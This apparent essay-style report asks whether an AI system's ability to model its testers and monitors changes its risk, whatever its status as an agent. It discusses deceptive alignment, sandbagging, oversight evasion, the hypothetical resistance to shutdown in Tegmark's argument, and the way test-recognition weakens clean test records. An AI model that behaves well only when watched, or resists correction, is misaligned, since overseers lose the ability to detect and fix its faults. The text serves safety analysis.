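# Why a machine's model of its overseers matters for safety, whatever kind of thing the machine is

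## Servomechanisms, overseers and the classification question

AI companies test their systems before release, monitor them in use and retrain them when they misbehave. An *overseer* is any person, program or process that tests, monitors, grades or corrects a system. Most machines have no internal representation of their overseers. A kettle boils water the same way in a safety laboratory as in a kitchen, because no part of it detects the inspector. But some AI systems built on language models can represent who checks them, when, and what follows from a check, and can behave accordingly.

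Researchers disagree about how much a machine's model of its overseers matters for safety. Their disagreement has become mixed up with an older dispute about whether a machine that pursues targets is really an agent or only a mechanism that behaves like one. This older dispute, the *classification question*, took its modern form in the 1940s, when engineers were learning to build weapons that steer themselves.

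### Feedback and purpose

A thermostat compares the temperature of a room with the temperature someone has set. If the room is colder, the thermostat switches the heating on, and when the room reaches the set temperature, it switches the heating off. Engineers call this negative feedback, which means that a device measures the gap between the present state and a target and acts to reduce it. A heat-seeking missile, in its simplest design, steers by negative feedback. A sensor in the nose measures the angle between the missile's course and the source of heat, and the fins turn the missile to reduce that angle. The sensor keeps measuring, so the missile can follow an aircraft that swerves.

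Machines that steer toward a target in this way are *servomechanisms*. The principle is much older than electronics. *The Things We Do* illustrates it with the water clock of Ktesibios, which kept time only if the water in the vessel feeding it stayed at a constant level, and with the modern flush toilet, which refills similarly.

Feedback can shrink a gap or widen it, depending on the size of each correction. Suppose a machine corrects by *k* times the remaining gap at each step. The new gap is then (1 − *k*) times the old one. With *k* at 0.5, a gap of 8 shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1. With *k* at 2.5, each step multiplies the gap by −1.5, so the machine overshoots by more each time and a gap of 8 becomes −12, then 18, then −27.

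In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow based a theory of purpose on this. They noticed that the runaway oscillation of a badly tuned machine closely resembles a symptom of cerebellar disease, in which a patient's hand swings more and more widely as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, traces the essay to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that had to forecast where an enemy plane would be by the time a shell could reach it.

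Rosenblueth and colleagues studied an object only through its inputs and outputs, leaving aside its internal structure. They called behavior purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed toward some final condition. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this definition, but a clock does not, because its motion is orderly but has no end state. They added that all purposeful behavior needs negative feedback, meaning signals from the goal at some time. The essay is not fully consistent here, because it also admits purposeful acts that are too fast for feedback to guide, such as a snake's strike. They then ranked feedback-controlled behavior by how much prediction it requires. An amoeba merely follows a source, a cat predicts one path when it runs to where the mouse is going to be, and a person throwing a stone at a moving target has to predict two paths at once.

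Machines and organisms both have places on that scale. Rosenblueth and colleagues reported that no qualitative difference between the two groups had appeared "so far", a qualification that readers tend to miss. The claim also covers only behavior, and they found deep internal differences in materials, energy use and the way signals travel.

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) argued that the definitions were far too broad. He observed that, on their account of behavior, even a perfectly static object "behaves" as long as other things move around it. He also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in a human purpose. A missile, for example, could be aiming at the hot exhaust, the aircraft, or the point in space where the fuse goes off. The physics of its flight fits all three,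 and the people who built it supply the answer. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, listing Taylor's complaints with some exasperation and remarking that he seemed to object to nearly everything in the original essay.

Taylor's point about goals is a good one, but it is about the word "purpose". An engineer will predict the same flight path whether or not they accept his point. Much of the classification question today is whether the same is true of more complicated machines.

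### Language-model agents

A language model is an artificial neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of a text. They usually train it first on trillions of words, then in further stages teach it to hold a conversation and to favor the kinds of answer that people rank highly (Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*). A language-model agent is a larger system built around such a model. Its other software, often called scaffolding, gives the model memory and lets it search the web, run programs or operate a computer.

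No accepted definition separates chatbots from agents. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 67 deployed systems without trying to settle the matter, looking for a combination of four properties that a system can have to different degrees. Such a system can reach a goal without exact instructions, affects the world with little human mediation, acts as if it were pursuing an objective, and can make plans and carry them out step by step. Because of the "as if", a system can be counted as agentic without a view on what is going on inside it. The index also places the 1943 essay among the origins of the idea of artificial agency.

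A coding agent resembles a servomechanism. When asked to repair a program that fails its tests, it edits the code, runs the tests, reads the error messages and edits again until the tests pass. The failing tests correspond to the gap that a servomechanism works to close. Training, which happens before the agent runs, is also a feedback loop, in which the network's numerical weights are repeatedly adjusted to reduce a measured error.

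A thermostat, though, gets its signal from the room, while a language model in the later stages of training gets part of its signal from overseers, the people who rank its answers. A system that can represent its overseers can therefore represent a source of the corrections that shape it, which no thermostat does.

Luciano Floridi (2023) argues in *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* that language models are agents even though they do not think, reason or understand anything. They work on the form of texts and have no access to the meaning, yet they act successfully and can "learn" (the quotation marks are his) to act better. A sea wave, by contrast, makes a difference to the world but can never learn to make another or a better one. Floridi concludes that humanity has separated the ability to act successfully from the need for intelligence. Much of his evidence against understanding consists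 of mistakes by the chatbots of early 2023, such as a muddle over the name of "Laura's mother's only daughter", and is now outdated. But the separation does not depend on that evidence, because if acting well and improving suffice for agency, a system can be an agent whether or not it understands.

Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency*, reject the premise that language models are agents, and complain that Floridi and the industry both take it for granted. They start from embodied theories of mind, which model agency on living bodies. On their account, an agent must be the product of its own activity, generate its own norms or goals, and be the origin and sustained source of its dealings with the environment. They argue that a language model fails the first condition because what it does doesn't even directly affect it, and the second because it generated none of its norms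 or goals. It only partly fails the third. They classify it instead as an "interlocutor automaton", a library that talks.

Floridi does not discuss missiles, but his criterion seems to separate a language model from a missile and place the missile nearer to the wave, because a missile corrects its course without getting any better at flying. Barandiaran and Almendros's conditions classify neither machine as an agent. The missile fails them because engineers made it and someone else chose its target. The two accounts therefore disagree on whether the missile and the model belong in the same category, though they broadly agree on what a language model does. Barandiaran and Almendros do not treat the verdict "not an agent" as reassuring. They warn that dismissive descriptions of language models leave out the models' real capacity, including their capacity to put society at risk.

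Other philosophers prefer to avoid discrete categories. Millière and Buckner report Leonard Dung's proposal that agency has several dimensions, which can be scored independently. Language models score low on autonomy, because they wait for a prompt, and on efficacy, because they have no direct physical effect, but they do show goal-directedness. The low efficacy score fits a chatbot better than an agent with tools. Casper and colleagues give the autonomous hacking of websites as an example of harm that an agentic system can do directly. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance also avoids discrete categories, but in a different way. On his view, a thing has beliefs and goals if treating it as though it had them predicts its behavior well.

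### What it takes to represent an overseer

A system has an *overseer model* if it internally represents when and how its overseer checks it and what follows from a check, and can use that representation to choose its behavior. A *cue detector* is a mechanism that changes the system's behavior in response to a fixed sign of a check, without representing what the check is or does.

Suppose a switch on a boiler's service hatch makes the boiler burn cleanly when the hatch is open and dirtily when it is shut. An inspector who opens the hatch to insert a probe will always get a clean reading. The switch is a cue detector. It has no information about inspectors, so if the inspector samples the smoke from the roof instead, the hatch stays shut and the boiler fails the inspection. Now suppose a caretaker controls the boiler instead. He has an overseer model, because he knows that the inspector comes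 on the first Monday of the month, that she samples the flue, and that a bad reading closes the building. If he learns that the visit has moved to Thursday, or that she will sample from the roof, he will adjust so that she still gets a clean reading. The readings from a single ordinary Monday would not show whether the switch or the caretaker was in control.

Millière and Buckner offer a modest general standard for whether a neural network has a "world model", which would be something like the caretaker's knowledge. The model has to mirror the structure of some part of the system's environment, and the system's success has to depend on that mirroring. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small network that researchers trained only on written records of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers later found that they could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity.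 When they changed the representation of a single square, the network's next move changed to fit the altered board. The analogous experiment for an overseer model would alter a system's internal representation of, say, whether a grader will read the answer, and then check whether the answer changes to fit.

The same example also shows why the line should not be drawn too sharply. Further study suggested that Othello-GPT relies on a large collection of local rules, some of them in conflict, rather than a single consistent picture of the board. A system's representation of its overseers could be similar. A system with several hundred cue detectors, each for a different sign of a test, might be hard to distinguish from one with a patchy overseer model, and perhaps there would be no fact about which it was. The boiler's switch and the caretaker are still easy to tell apart, because only the caretaker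 can use news about the inspector.

A system's model of its overseers has many innocent uses. For example, it can help the system write the kind of report its reviewer needs. The worry is about some less innocent uses.

*Deceptive alignment* is behaving as the developers want during training or testing in order to keep a different goal from being corrected. The human equivalent is an employee on probation who follows every rule but plans to ignore them once the contract becomes permanent. On most accounts, deceptive alignment requires a goal that extends beyond training and some understanding of what training is.

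*Sandbagging* is deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. A golfer, for example, might lose a few casual rounds on purpose to get a generous handicap and then win the tournament. People disagree about what "deliberately" can mean for a machine.

*Oversight evasion* is a broader term. It means acting so that monitoring or correction fails to catch or change what the system does. A driver who brakes for a speed camera and accelerates once past it evades oversight without a long-term plan or any hidden goal beyond getting home early.

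### Degree, kind and risk

Two things differ in *degree* when they have different amounts of the same property. They differ in *kind* when one has a property that the other lacks and could not acquire by having more of what it already has. A three-meter ladder and a five-meter ladder differ in degree, but only the longer one will get a person over a four-meter wall. People who argue about machines sometimes forget that differences in degree can have all-or-nothing consequences. They either infer from a new consequence that the machine is a new kind of thing, or deny the consequence because the machine is not a new kind of thing.

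In their 1943 essay, Rosenblueth and colleagues suggest that the apparent gap between humans and other mammals may lie partly in how many orders of prediction a nervous system can manage. On this account, humans are on the same scale as a cat chasing a mouse, but far enough along it to shoot with a bow.

Someone can hold that a missile and a language model are both mechanisms that reduce errors, with no mind or true agency in either, and still accept that only the language model represents the people who test it. The missile's internal states track a source of heat. An officer at the test range decides whether the batch passes, but nothing in the guidance system varies with her decision or her presence. An engineer could wire the missile to fly differently whenever test equipment is plugged in, but that would be the same case as the boiler's hatch. A language model tracks whatever its training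 made useful to track, which can include graders, tests and the consequences of failing them. Tracking graders as well as heat sources requires no new ingredient, since the language model simply represents more things than the missile does, including its overseer.

A critic might reply that the two machines differ in kind after all, because only one of them represents its overseer. In a sense this is right, but by that rule a longer ladder differs in kind from a shorter one if only the longer one reaches over the wall. The claim that matters in this debate is the narrower one that the missile and the model do not differ in *agency*, which is compatible with any number of differences in what they can represent.

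We can find out what a trained language model represents only by examining it. It is a mistake to argue that a language model is only a device for reducing prediction error and so cannot contain anything as elaborate as a picture of its testers. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. The argument mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does, and it overlooks later training, which has other objectives.

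The safety implications of such an examination depend on the system's *risk profile*, which covers the failures it is capable of, how likely and how grave they are, and how well tests reveal them. A missile can oscillate because its corrections are too strong, or it can lock on to the wrong source of heat. These failures may be deadly, but test firings will show how often they happen if conditions on the range resemble those in use. An overseer model seems most likely to affect how well tests reveal failures, because the test is one of the things the system represents.

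This leaves two questions. Does the ability to model overseers change the risks a system poses, whatever kind of thing the system is? If so, is the classification question *idle*, meaning that no answer to it would change any prediction or decision? A yes to the first does not imply a yes to the second. Even if the ability makes both agents and mere mechanisms more dangerous, whether a system is an agent or a mechanism could still affect what it will do next or what its developers should do about it.

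## The case that modeling overseers changes the risk whatever the system is

The case that an overseer model changes the danger a system poses, whatever kind of thing the system is, rests on three premises.

1. Tests and corrections are a guide to a system's behavior in ordinary use, and a way of improving it, only so far as that behavior does not depend on whether anyone is checking.
2. An overseer model lets a system's behavior depend on whether anyone is checking.
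3. Researchers can describe an overseer model, and behavior that depends on it, without deciding whether the system is an agent.

If all three are true, a system's risks change when it acquires a model of its overseers, whether or not the system counts as an agent.

Suppose a company gives a model several hundred test tasks, sees no failures and releases it. The company is assuming that the tests included whatever would cause failures in ordinary use. Retraining relies on a similar assumption. Developers adjust the model using graded episodes and expect the improvement to carry over to ungraded ones. If the model's behavior depends on whether it is being graded, the improvement may not carry over, and if the model never fails while being graded, developers see no failures to correct.

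Tests can still be useful when a system behaves differently while being checked, just as a butcher can use a scale that reads ten grams heavy if he knows about the error. But to measure that difference, the company would have to observe the system without the system being able to tell. If the company could do that reliably, it would have little need for its other tests.

The word "lets" in the premise about overseer models is weaker than "makes". The caretaker who knows when the boiler inspector is coming might still run the boiler cleanly all month, and a system might use its overseer model only to write clearer reports. Even so, the model makes test results harder to interpret. A clean record from a boiler with no switch on its hatch suggests that it burns cleanly in conditions like those of the inspection, but a clean record from the caretaker could mean either that he always runs the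 boiler well or that he does so only on inspection days. More inspections of the same kind will not settle which. A risk profile includes how well tests reveal failures, so the profile has changed even if the caretaker is honest.

People who disagree about how much agency matters still support the premise that a system's modeling of its overseers can be described without the word "agent". In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of a textbook on AI safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) define situational awareness as a system's ability to understand what it is, recognize its circumstances and adapt to them. Researchers measure it by behavior, for example by asking a model to answer in German if it is an AI and in English if it is not. Grey and Segerie write that a system with no consciousness at all could still be dangerous if it can tell when someone is overseeing it and changes its behavior strategically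 to suit.

That is close to the argument above, but it concerns consciousness, while the classification question concerns agency. Grey and Segerie also require the system to understand its own goals and plan accordingly, which seems to reintroduce agency. They can do this because they define agency by behavior too, as consistently steering outcomes toward a target despite obstacles. A chess program is an agent by that definition, and so, presumably, is a heat-seeking missile. Barandiaran and Almendros would not call any of these agents, but they could still accept every statement about what the system represents and how its behavior varies.

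Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, go further and propose building a system that models agents without being one. Their "Scientist AI" would explain observations and answer questions with probabilities. They expect it to be able to predict the behavior of deceptive agents without pursuing goals of its own, much as a criminologist can study fraud without committing it. If they are right, a system can model its overseers in practice without being an agent. Their proposal also suggests that an overseer model might do little in a system with no goals and few available actions. They rate agency by degrees, according to a system's intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the actions open to it), and they think the degree of agency helps to distinguish a dangerous competitor from a useful tool. They would therefore not accept that agency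 is irrelevant to the risk.

Researchers can test for a representation without a theory of agency by altering it, as they did with Othello-GPT. So the premise does more than move the dispute from "agent" to "represent", even if the two words are equally disputed.

### Why an inspector is not like a hill

Most obstacles that a machine has to cope with don't make its tests less informative. For example, a missile that uses a terrain map to fly low between hills is more dangerous to its targets, but engineers learn as much from testing it as before, because they can choose a range with hills and the missile will treat those hills like any others. A missile that recognizes and dodges air defenses is closer to the case of overseers, because it tracks people who are trying to stop it. But those people are enemy gunners, and the missile flies the same way whether or not its makers are recording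 the flight.

Tests can mislead even when a machine has no model of anyone. A missile that passes every firing in a dry desert may fail in snow. Engineers who suspect this can test the missile in snow, because the usual remedy is to reproduce in the test whatever condition causes the failure in use. This remedy doesn't work when a system fails only if it isn't being tested, because no test can reproduce that condition. Engineers can disguise the test, or gather evidence from real use without the system detecting it, but their success then depends on how well the system models them.

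Developers also rely on overseers both to supply evidence that a system is safe and to start correcting it if it is not. A system that behaves well only under observation defeats both purposes, because developers see a clean record and have no reason to retrain it. Testing may also miss an ordinary fault, but after an accident engineers can usually recreate the circumstances and watch the fault occur. If a fault depends on the absence of overseers, the system may behave well when engineers try to recreate the accident, because they are observing it again.

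Grey and Segerie claim more broadly that other technologies do not actively try to resist attempts to mitigate their effects. "Actively try" again implies agency, which the argument does not need. Developers have a problem as soon as the system's behavior varies with its information about the test, whether or not anything in the system is trying to resist.

### The good regulator theorem

A result from control theory narrows the apparent gap between a machine that steers, which seems a matter of engineering, and one that models its overseers, which seems a matter of psychology. The result is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) studied regulators, meaning anything that keeps outcomes steady in spite of disturbances. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant, and the disturbances include the wind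 and the angle of the bird's flight. The system to be regulated is the bird and the gun, and the regulator is whatever goes on in the hunter's brain.

Conant and Ashby measured success by the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero if the same outcome always occurs, and it grows as the outcomes spread out. Two equally likely outcomes have an entropy of one bit, and a 90–10 split has about 0.47 bits. An optimal regulator makes H(Z) as small as possible. This measure is slightly odd because a hunter who misses every time also has an entropy of zero.

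According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator follows a fixed rule that assigns one response to each state of the system. To see why, suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in a way that leads to outcome A and sometimes in a way that leads to outcome B. If it shifted its responses toward whichever outcome is already more common overall, the outcomes would become less evenly distributed and their entropy would fall, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator therefore gets a single outcome from each state. Several responses may lead to that outcome, but the regulator can drop all except one without affecting the result, which leaves a fixed rule.

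Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system because the mapping turns the system's states into the regulator's actions. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* gives the example of a thermostat that measures random changes in the outside temperature. If the thermostat has one heating level for each outside temperature, its settings are a sort of translation of those temperatures.

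The paper also distinguishes control by error from control by cause, which bears on overseers. A center in a cow's brain generates heat when the temperature of the blood falls, which is control by error. But when icy air blows past the cow, the temperature in its brain rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold before it reaches the blood. Conant and Ashby regard control by error as a primitive method that can never remove all variation, since the error has to occur before anything responds to it, whereas control by cause can in principle be perfect.

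Overseers ordinarily correct a system after an error, when it misbehaves, someone notices, and they retrain it. A system that detects signs of an approaching check and adjusts beforehand is instead using control by cause, and could in principle avoid every correction. A cow does something equivalent when its skin senses cold and its body responds before its internal temperature falls. The system needs better information about the source of the disturbance, in this case the overseer, but it doesn't need to be a new kind of machine.

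The theorem doesn't help much beyond this. Conant and Ashby themselves point out that a regulator can be just as successful without being a model, and say only that such regulators are unnecessarily complex. John Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, calls their paper's title and summary perhaps the most misleading he has seen on a mathematics paper. He thinks the claim is false if making a model has its usual meaning of reconstructing a system's variables and structure from partial information.

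The mapping can also be trivial. Suppose the state is whether an overseer is watching, the system can behave well or badly, and it is corrected only when it behaves badly while watched. If its only target is to avoid correction, it can succeed by always behaving well. That rule gives the same response in both states, so it contains no information about the overseer. The system needs to respond differently when watched only if it is also steering toward something that bad behavior brings, such as a higher score for less work. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a system that gains nothing by misbehaving to model its overseer.

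Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove a replacement theorem that covers every good regulator, at least among deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. They count a thermostat as a good regulator if, from some starting conditions, the room stays within an acceptable range, say 19 to 25 °C, indefinitely. They show that an observer can always interpret such a regulator as having beliefs about its environment, which it updates as it receives new sensor input. These beliefs depend on the observer as much as on the regulator, so a different observer might attribute different ones, and they too may be trivial. A "model" in this sense is too weak for the argument about overseers, which requires an internal state that the system can use when the checks change, as the caretaker uses the news that the inspection has moved to Thursday.

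None of this settles whether regulators are agents. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), a critique of the idea that computation is enough for a mind, fully accepts that regulation requires internal models. A thermostat has one, and nobody concludes that it is conscious. The critique argues that genuine agency needs a metabolism and a particular kind of physical organization, which the theorem does not address. Even on this demanding view of agency, a machine that is not an agent can still contain a model of what it regulates.

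### How large a gap an overseer model could open

The argument so far shows that watched and unwatched behavior can differ, but not how large the difference can be. A simple calculation gives a limit, which was derived for this report and is not a published result.

Let *w* be the rate at which a system misbehaves when watched and *u* the rate when unwatched. The oversight gap is *g* = *u* − *w*. Now treat what the system does in each episode as a guess about whether anyone is watching, so that misbehavior counts as the guess "unwatched" and good behavior as the guess "watched". The guess is correct in a share *u* of the unwatched episodes and in a share 1 − *w* of the watched ones. The average of these two shares is the balanced accuracy of the guess:

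(*u* + 1 − *w*) / 2 = (1 + *g*) / 2

Balanced accuracy is 0.5 for coin tosses and 1 for perfect guessing. It gives watched and unwatched episodes equal weight, so it doesn't matter that tests are far rarer than ordinary use. Let *a* be the best balanced accuracy that the system could achieve with the information it has. Its behavior is one of the guesses it could make, so (1 + *g*)/2 cannot exceed *a*, and therefore

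*g* ≤ 2*a* − 1

The rate of misbehavior in unwatched use is then at most *w* + 2*a* − 1.

Suppose developers run 300 independent tests and see no failures. If the true failure rate under test, *w*, were 1%, the chance of this result would be 0.99^300, or about 0.05. Higher rates would make it even less likely, so the developers can put a 95% upper limit on *w* of about 1%. With 3,000 tests and no failures, the limit is about 0.1%. Adding 2*a* − 1 to the limit on *w* gives the upper limit on the failure rate in unwatched use.

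| Best balanced accuracy *a* | Ceiling after 300 clean tests | Ceiling after 3,000 clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.55 | 11% | 10.1% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 80.1% |

A system with *a* at 0.55 is only slightly better than chance at telling tests from use, yet the ceiling is eleven times what it would be if the system could not tell them apart at all. Running ten times as many tests hardly lowers the ceiling, because it shrinks only the contribution from *w*. Making the tests harder to recognize, so that *a* falls from 0.9 to 0.55, lowers the ceiling by 70 percentage points. This holds for agents and mechanisms alike, because the derivation does not depend on what the system is.

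A system approaches this upper bound only if it misbehaves at almost every opportunity that looks unwatched, and there is no general reason to expect that. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* describes a spectrum that runs from a thermostat, through thermostats with better methods, toward an ideal maximizer that takes every chance to advance its goal. Real systems fall short of that ideal and can tend toward an outcome without taking every effective opportunity to bring it about. Experiments are needed to determine how often current models reason about their graders and how often they act on that reasoning.

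Even a system that misbehaved at every opportunity might not reach the ceiling. To keep a clean test record, it must almost never mistake a test for real use, so it will treat many real episodes as tests. Suppose the system scores how test-like each episode looks, and the scores for tests and for real use form two bell curves of equal width. With *a* at 0.9, a system that misbehaves in 1% of tests can then misbehave in about 59% of unwatched episodes, compared with a ceiling of 81%. With *a* at 0.55, it can misbehave in about 2%, compared with a ceiling of 11%. The ceiling is the right number for developers who know nothing about how the system's uncertainty is distributed, but it may be far too pessimistic for a system that is only slightly better than chance at telling tests from real use.

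An error in the other direction is more worrying. Developers might estimate *a* by asking a model whether it thinks it is in a test, or by training a separate program to read the answer from the model's internal activity. Either method can miss information that affects the model's behavior, just as a card player can react to an opponent's habits without being able to name them. The developers would then underestimate *a*, and the ceiling they calculate from it would be too low.

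A low figure may also go out of date. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) had several models rate the plausibility of the scenarios in MASK, a set of test prompts that pressure a model to lie. All the models except Gemma rated most groups of scenarios much less plausible than instructions written by real users, and larger, newer models tended to give especially low ratings. A scenario's implausibility is the sort of information that would raise *a*, though judging a scenario implausible is not the same as recognizing a test. Longer tasks could also raise *a*, since they give a system more to examine before it acts.

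The bound doesn't show whether an overseer model caused a gap. A cue detector can also cause one. The boiler's switch, for example, achieves an *a* of 1 if the inspector always opens the service hatch. Even snow can cause a gap if it falls only where nobody tests. The bound also gives every failure the same weight, however serious. A 1% failure rate over a million uses means 10,000 failures, which might all be misspelled names or might include the deletion of a hospital's records.

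### Missiles, goals and role-play

The idea that a machine can be dangerous without a mind long predates the recent worry about overseers. *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with powerful technologies, gives the example of a heat-seeking missile. The simplest explanation of the missile's behavior is that it has a goal of hitting its target, and a person being chased by it would probably not be reassured to hear that machines can't have goals. The article calls this a goal in a narrow sense and argues that only this kind matters to anyone in the machine's way. It also argues that being hit by a driverless car is equally bad whether or not the car is conscious. Brookings' *The HAL dilemma* similarly treats a dangerous machine's consciousness as irrelevant.

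The missile example shows that a machine can be dangerous even if Taylor is right to doubt that machines have purposes, but it doesn't show that modeling overseers adds to the danger, because the missile doesn't model any. Someone could accept everything the institute says about missiles and still think that ordinary testing is enough for AI.

*Friendly AI* (Tegmark, 2017), an excerpt from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, argues that the real risk from highly capable AI is competence, not malice. Tegmark imagines a robot whose only goal is to save sheep from a wolf. The robot will save no more sheep if it runs into a bomb, so it has a reason to avoid bombs even though nobody gave it a goal of survival. By the same reasoning, a very capable system would resist shutdown if it needed to keep running to achieve its goal, which he thinks is true of almost all goals. Its overseers could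 load their own goals into it only during a period that may be short, when it is clever enough to understand them but not yet powerful enough to refuse.

This gives a reason why a system might use an overseer model against its overseers, which the three premises do not. But Tegmark has to assume a system that pursues its goal very consistently, and the pseudo-agents that AI Impacts describes may not. He also mentions research on corrigibility, the attempt to design a system that does not care whether people shut it down and change its goals. A corrigible system could have a detailed overseer model without making its test results less reliable as evidence. The numbered argument assumes much less than Tegmark's and reaches a weaker conclusion, that developers can rely less on a clean record, without predicting what the system will do.

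Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, address agency more directly by describing a chatbot as role-playing a character. Given a description of a helpful assistant and the conversation so far, the language model produces text that such a character would plausibly produce, drawing on the many people and fictional characters in its training data. On this account, the chatbot has no literal beliefs or intentions and cannot literally deceive anyone, but it can play a character who deceives.

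In one of Shanahan and colleagues' examples, the chatbot plays a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows the car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. To stay in character, the chatbot has to lie to each buyer about the fact that buyer doesn't know, so its answers must depend on what the person asking can check. If the buyers were inspectors, the chatbot would be using a model of its overseers, even though nothing in the machine is literally a deceiver. Shanahan and colleagues add that a person could expose the dealer by playing each buyer in turn. That method works if the chatbot cannot tell a tester playing a buyer from a real buyer, and *a* measures its ability to tell them apart.

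Role-play can also give a model a motive of sorts. The AI that turns on people to save itself is a stock character in films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator*, and a model trained on many such stories may play the part when a conversation seems to call for it. If the chatbot can send email or use a bank account, the consequences are real. Shanahan and colleagues point out that a user who has sent money to a real account will get little consolation from learning that the chatbot was only playing a role. They write that the distinction between a system that acts for itself and one that only plays at doing so "starts to look a little moot" when role-play can affect the world.

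They are describing base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, and they say it is unclear how well the role-play description applies after further training. Today's agents have had a great deal of further training. But the point about the bank account holds even if role-play describes these agents poorly, because the user has still lost the money.

Some skeptics about machine goals accept this point. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry objects that stories of AI domination assume without argument that AIs would have unified drives like those of evolved animals. But he grants that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough, to the extent that AI systems can mimic deceptive people.

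A model that deceives someone may do the same harm whether it intends to deceive or is only playing a part, but the chances of catching it may differ. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* considers programs that try to recognize deception from a model's internal activity. When researchers prompt a model to deceive, it is unclear whether the model is trying to produce a false belief or treating the prompt as an instruction to play a part. If it is playing a part, there may be no deceptive intent for the detector to find. Buyers deceived by a model playing a car dealer would still overpay, but developers who relied on such a detector could miss the deception.

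## The case that the classification question is idle

If a model of its overseers makes a system harder to test, whether the system is an agent or a mere mechanism, it may seem that nobody needs to know which of the two it is. People have been impatient with questions like this since the early days of computing, and there are serious arguments for their view.

### Thinking machines and swimming submarines

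In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. He called the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", and he thought it absurd to answer it by looking at how people ordinarily use the words, since that would leave the answer to an opinion poll. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

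He still discussed it at length, because he accepted that people would disagree about whether the game was a fair substitute. He also conceded that a machine might fail the game while doing something that ought to count as thinking. He predicted that by the end of the century the use of words and educated opinion would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

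Turing also described a machine that performs badly on purpose because someone is examining it, which today we would call sandbagging. The interrogator might identify a machine by its perfect arithmetic, so Turing wrote that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes calculated to confuse the interrogator. In one of his sample exchanges, a witness takes about thirty seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and answers 105,621, which is 100 too low. Turing used the word "deliberately" without asking whether a machine can do anything deliberately. He didn't need to for his purposes, because the interrogator is fooled either way.

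In a 1984 keynote address, *The threats to computing science*, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra said that whether machines can think is about as relevant as whether submarines can swim. He was complaining that the founders of computing, Turing among them, had left the field confused about its subject. This is a little unfair to Turing, who had himself called the question meaningless.

The remark is a joke, but it suggests an argument. To judge how dangerous a submarine is, a navy asks how fast it travels, how deep it can dive, how much noise it makes and what weapons it carries. Once the navy has those answers, it learns nothing more by deciding whether the submarine swims. English speakers say that aircraft fly and that submarines don't swim, but this difference in usage doesn't affect how engineers design either one.

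The joke works because we already know how submarines move. A sailor who knows only that a shape in the water swims has still learned something, because things that swim are usually animals, and animals get hungry and can be frightened. So a word that tells people nothing when they know the details can still inform people who don't. Developers know a great deal about how they trained a language model, but their understanding of it is much closer to the sailor's understanding of the shape than to ours of submarines.

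### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a theory of why the question "but is it really an agent?" has so little content. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, we use its physical makeup and the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume it will do what it is designed to do, so we can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. To predict what the clock would do if someone pumped it full of liquid helium, we would have to go back to physics. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its position, and what it ought to want, given its purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants.

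Dennett's rule for filling in the beliefs is to credit the system with all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. The strategy works on people almost all the time. It also works on chess computers and on animals, whose behavior trap designers predict this way. Dennett extends it to clams, thermostats and even lightning, which an electrician once told him always "wants" to find the best way to ground.

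He argues that any system whose behavior we can predict reliably and in quantity with this strategy is a believer in the fullest sense. He denies that some further fact separates real believers from things we merely find it useful to treat as believers. To show how this depends on the observer, he imagines Martians who can predict every human action from physics alone, and so have no need to think of people as believers. But the patterns in human behavior that we find by taking the intentional stance would still be there, and how well the stance predicts is an objective matter.

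The stance may seem to apply too easily, since it applies even to thermostats. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition" that helps with this objection. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. The description "it wants food" unites them. A thermostat's behavior already has a simple mechanical explanation, so talk of its wants adds little. Dennett similarly observes that the thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different equipment, so its "belief" is only loosely about temperature. This reinterpretation becomes harder as a system gains more ways of finding out about temperature and can do more with the information.

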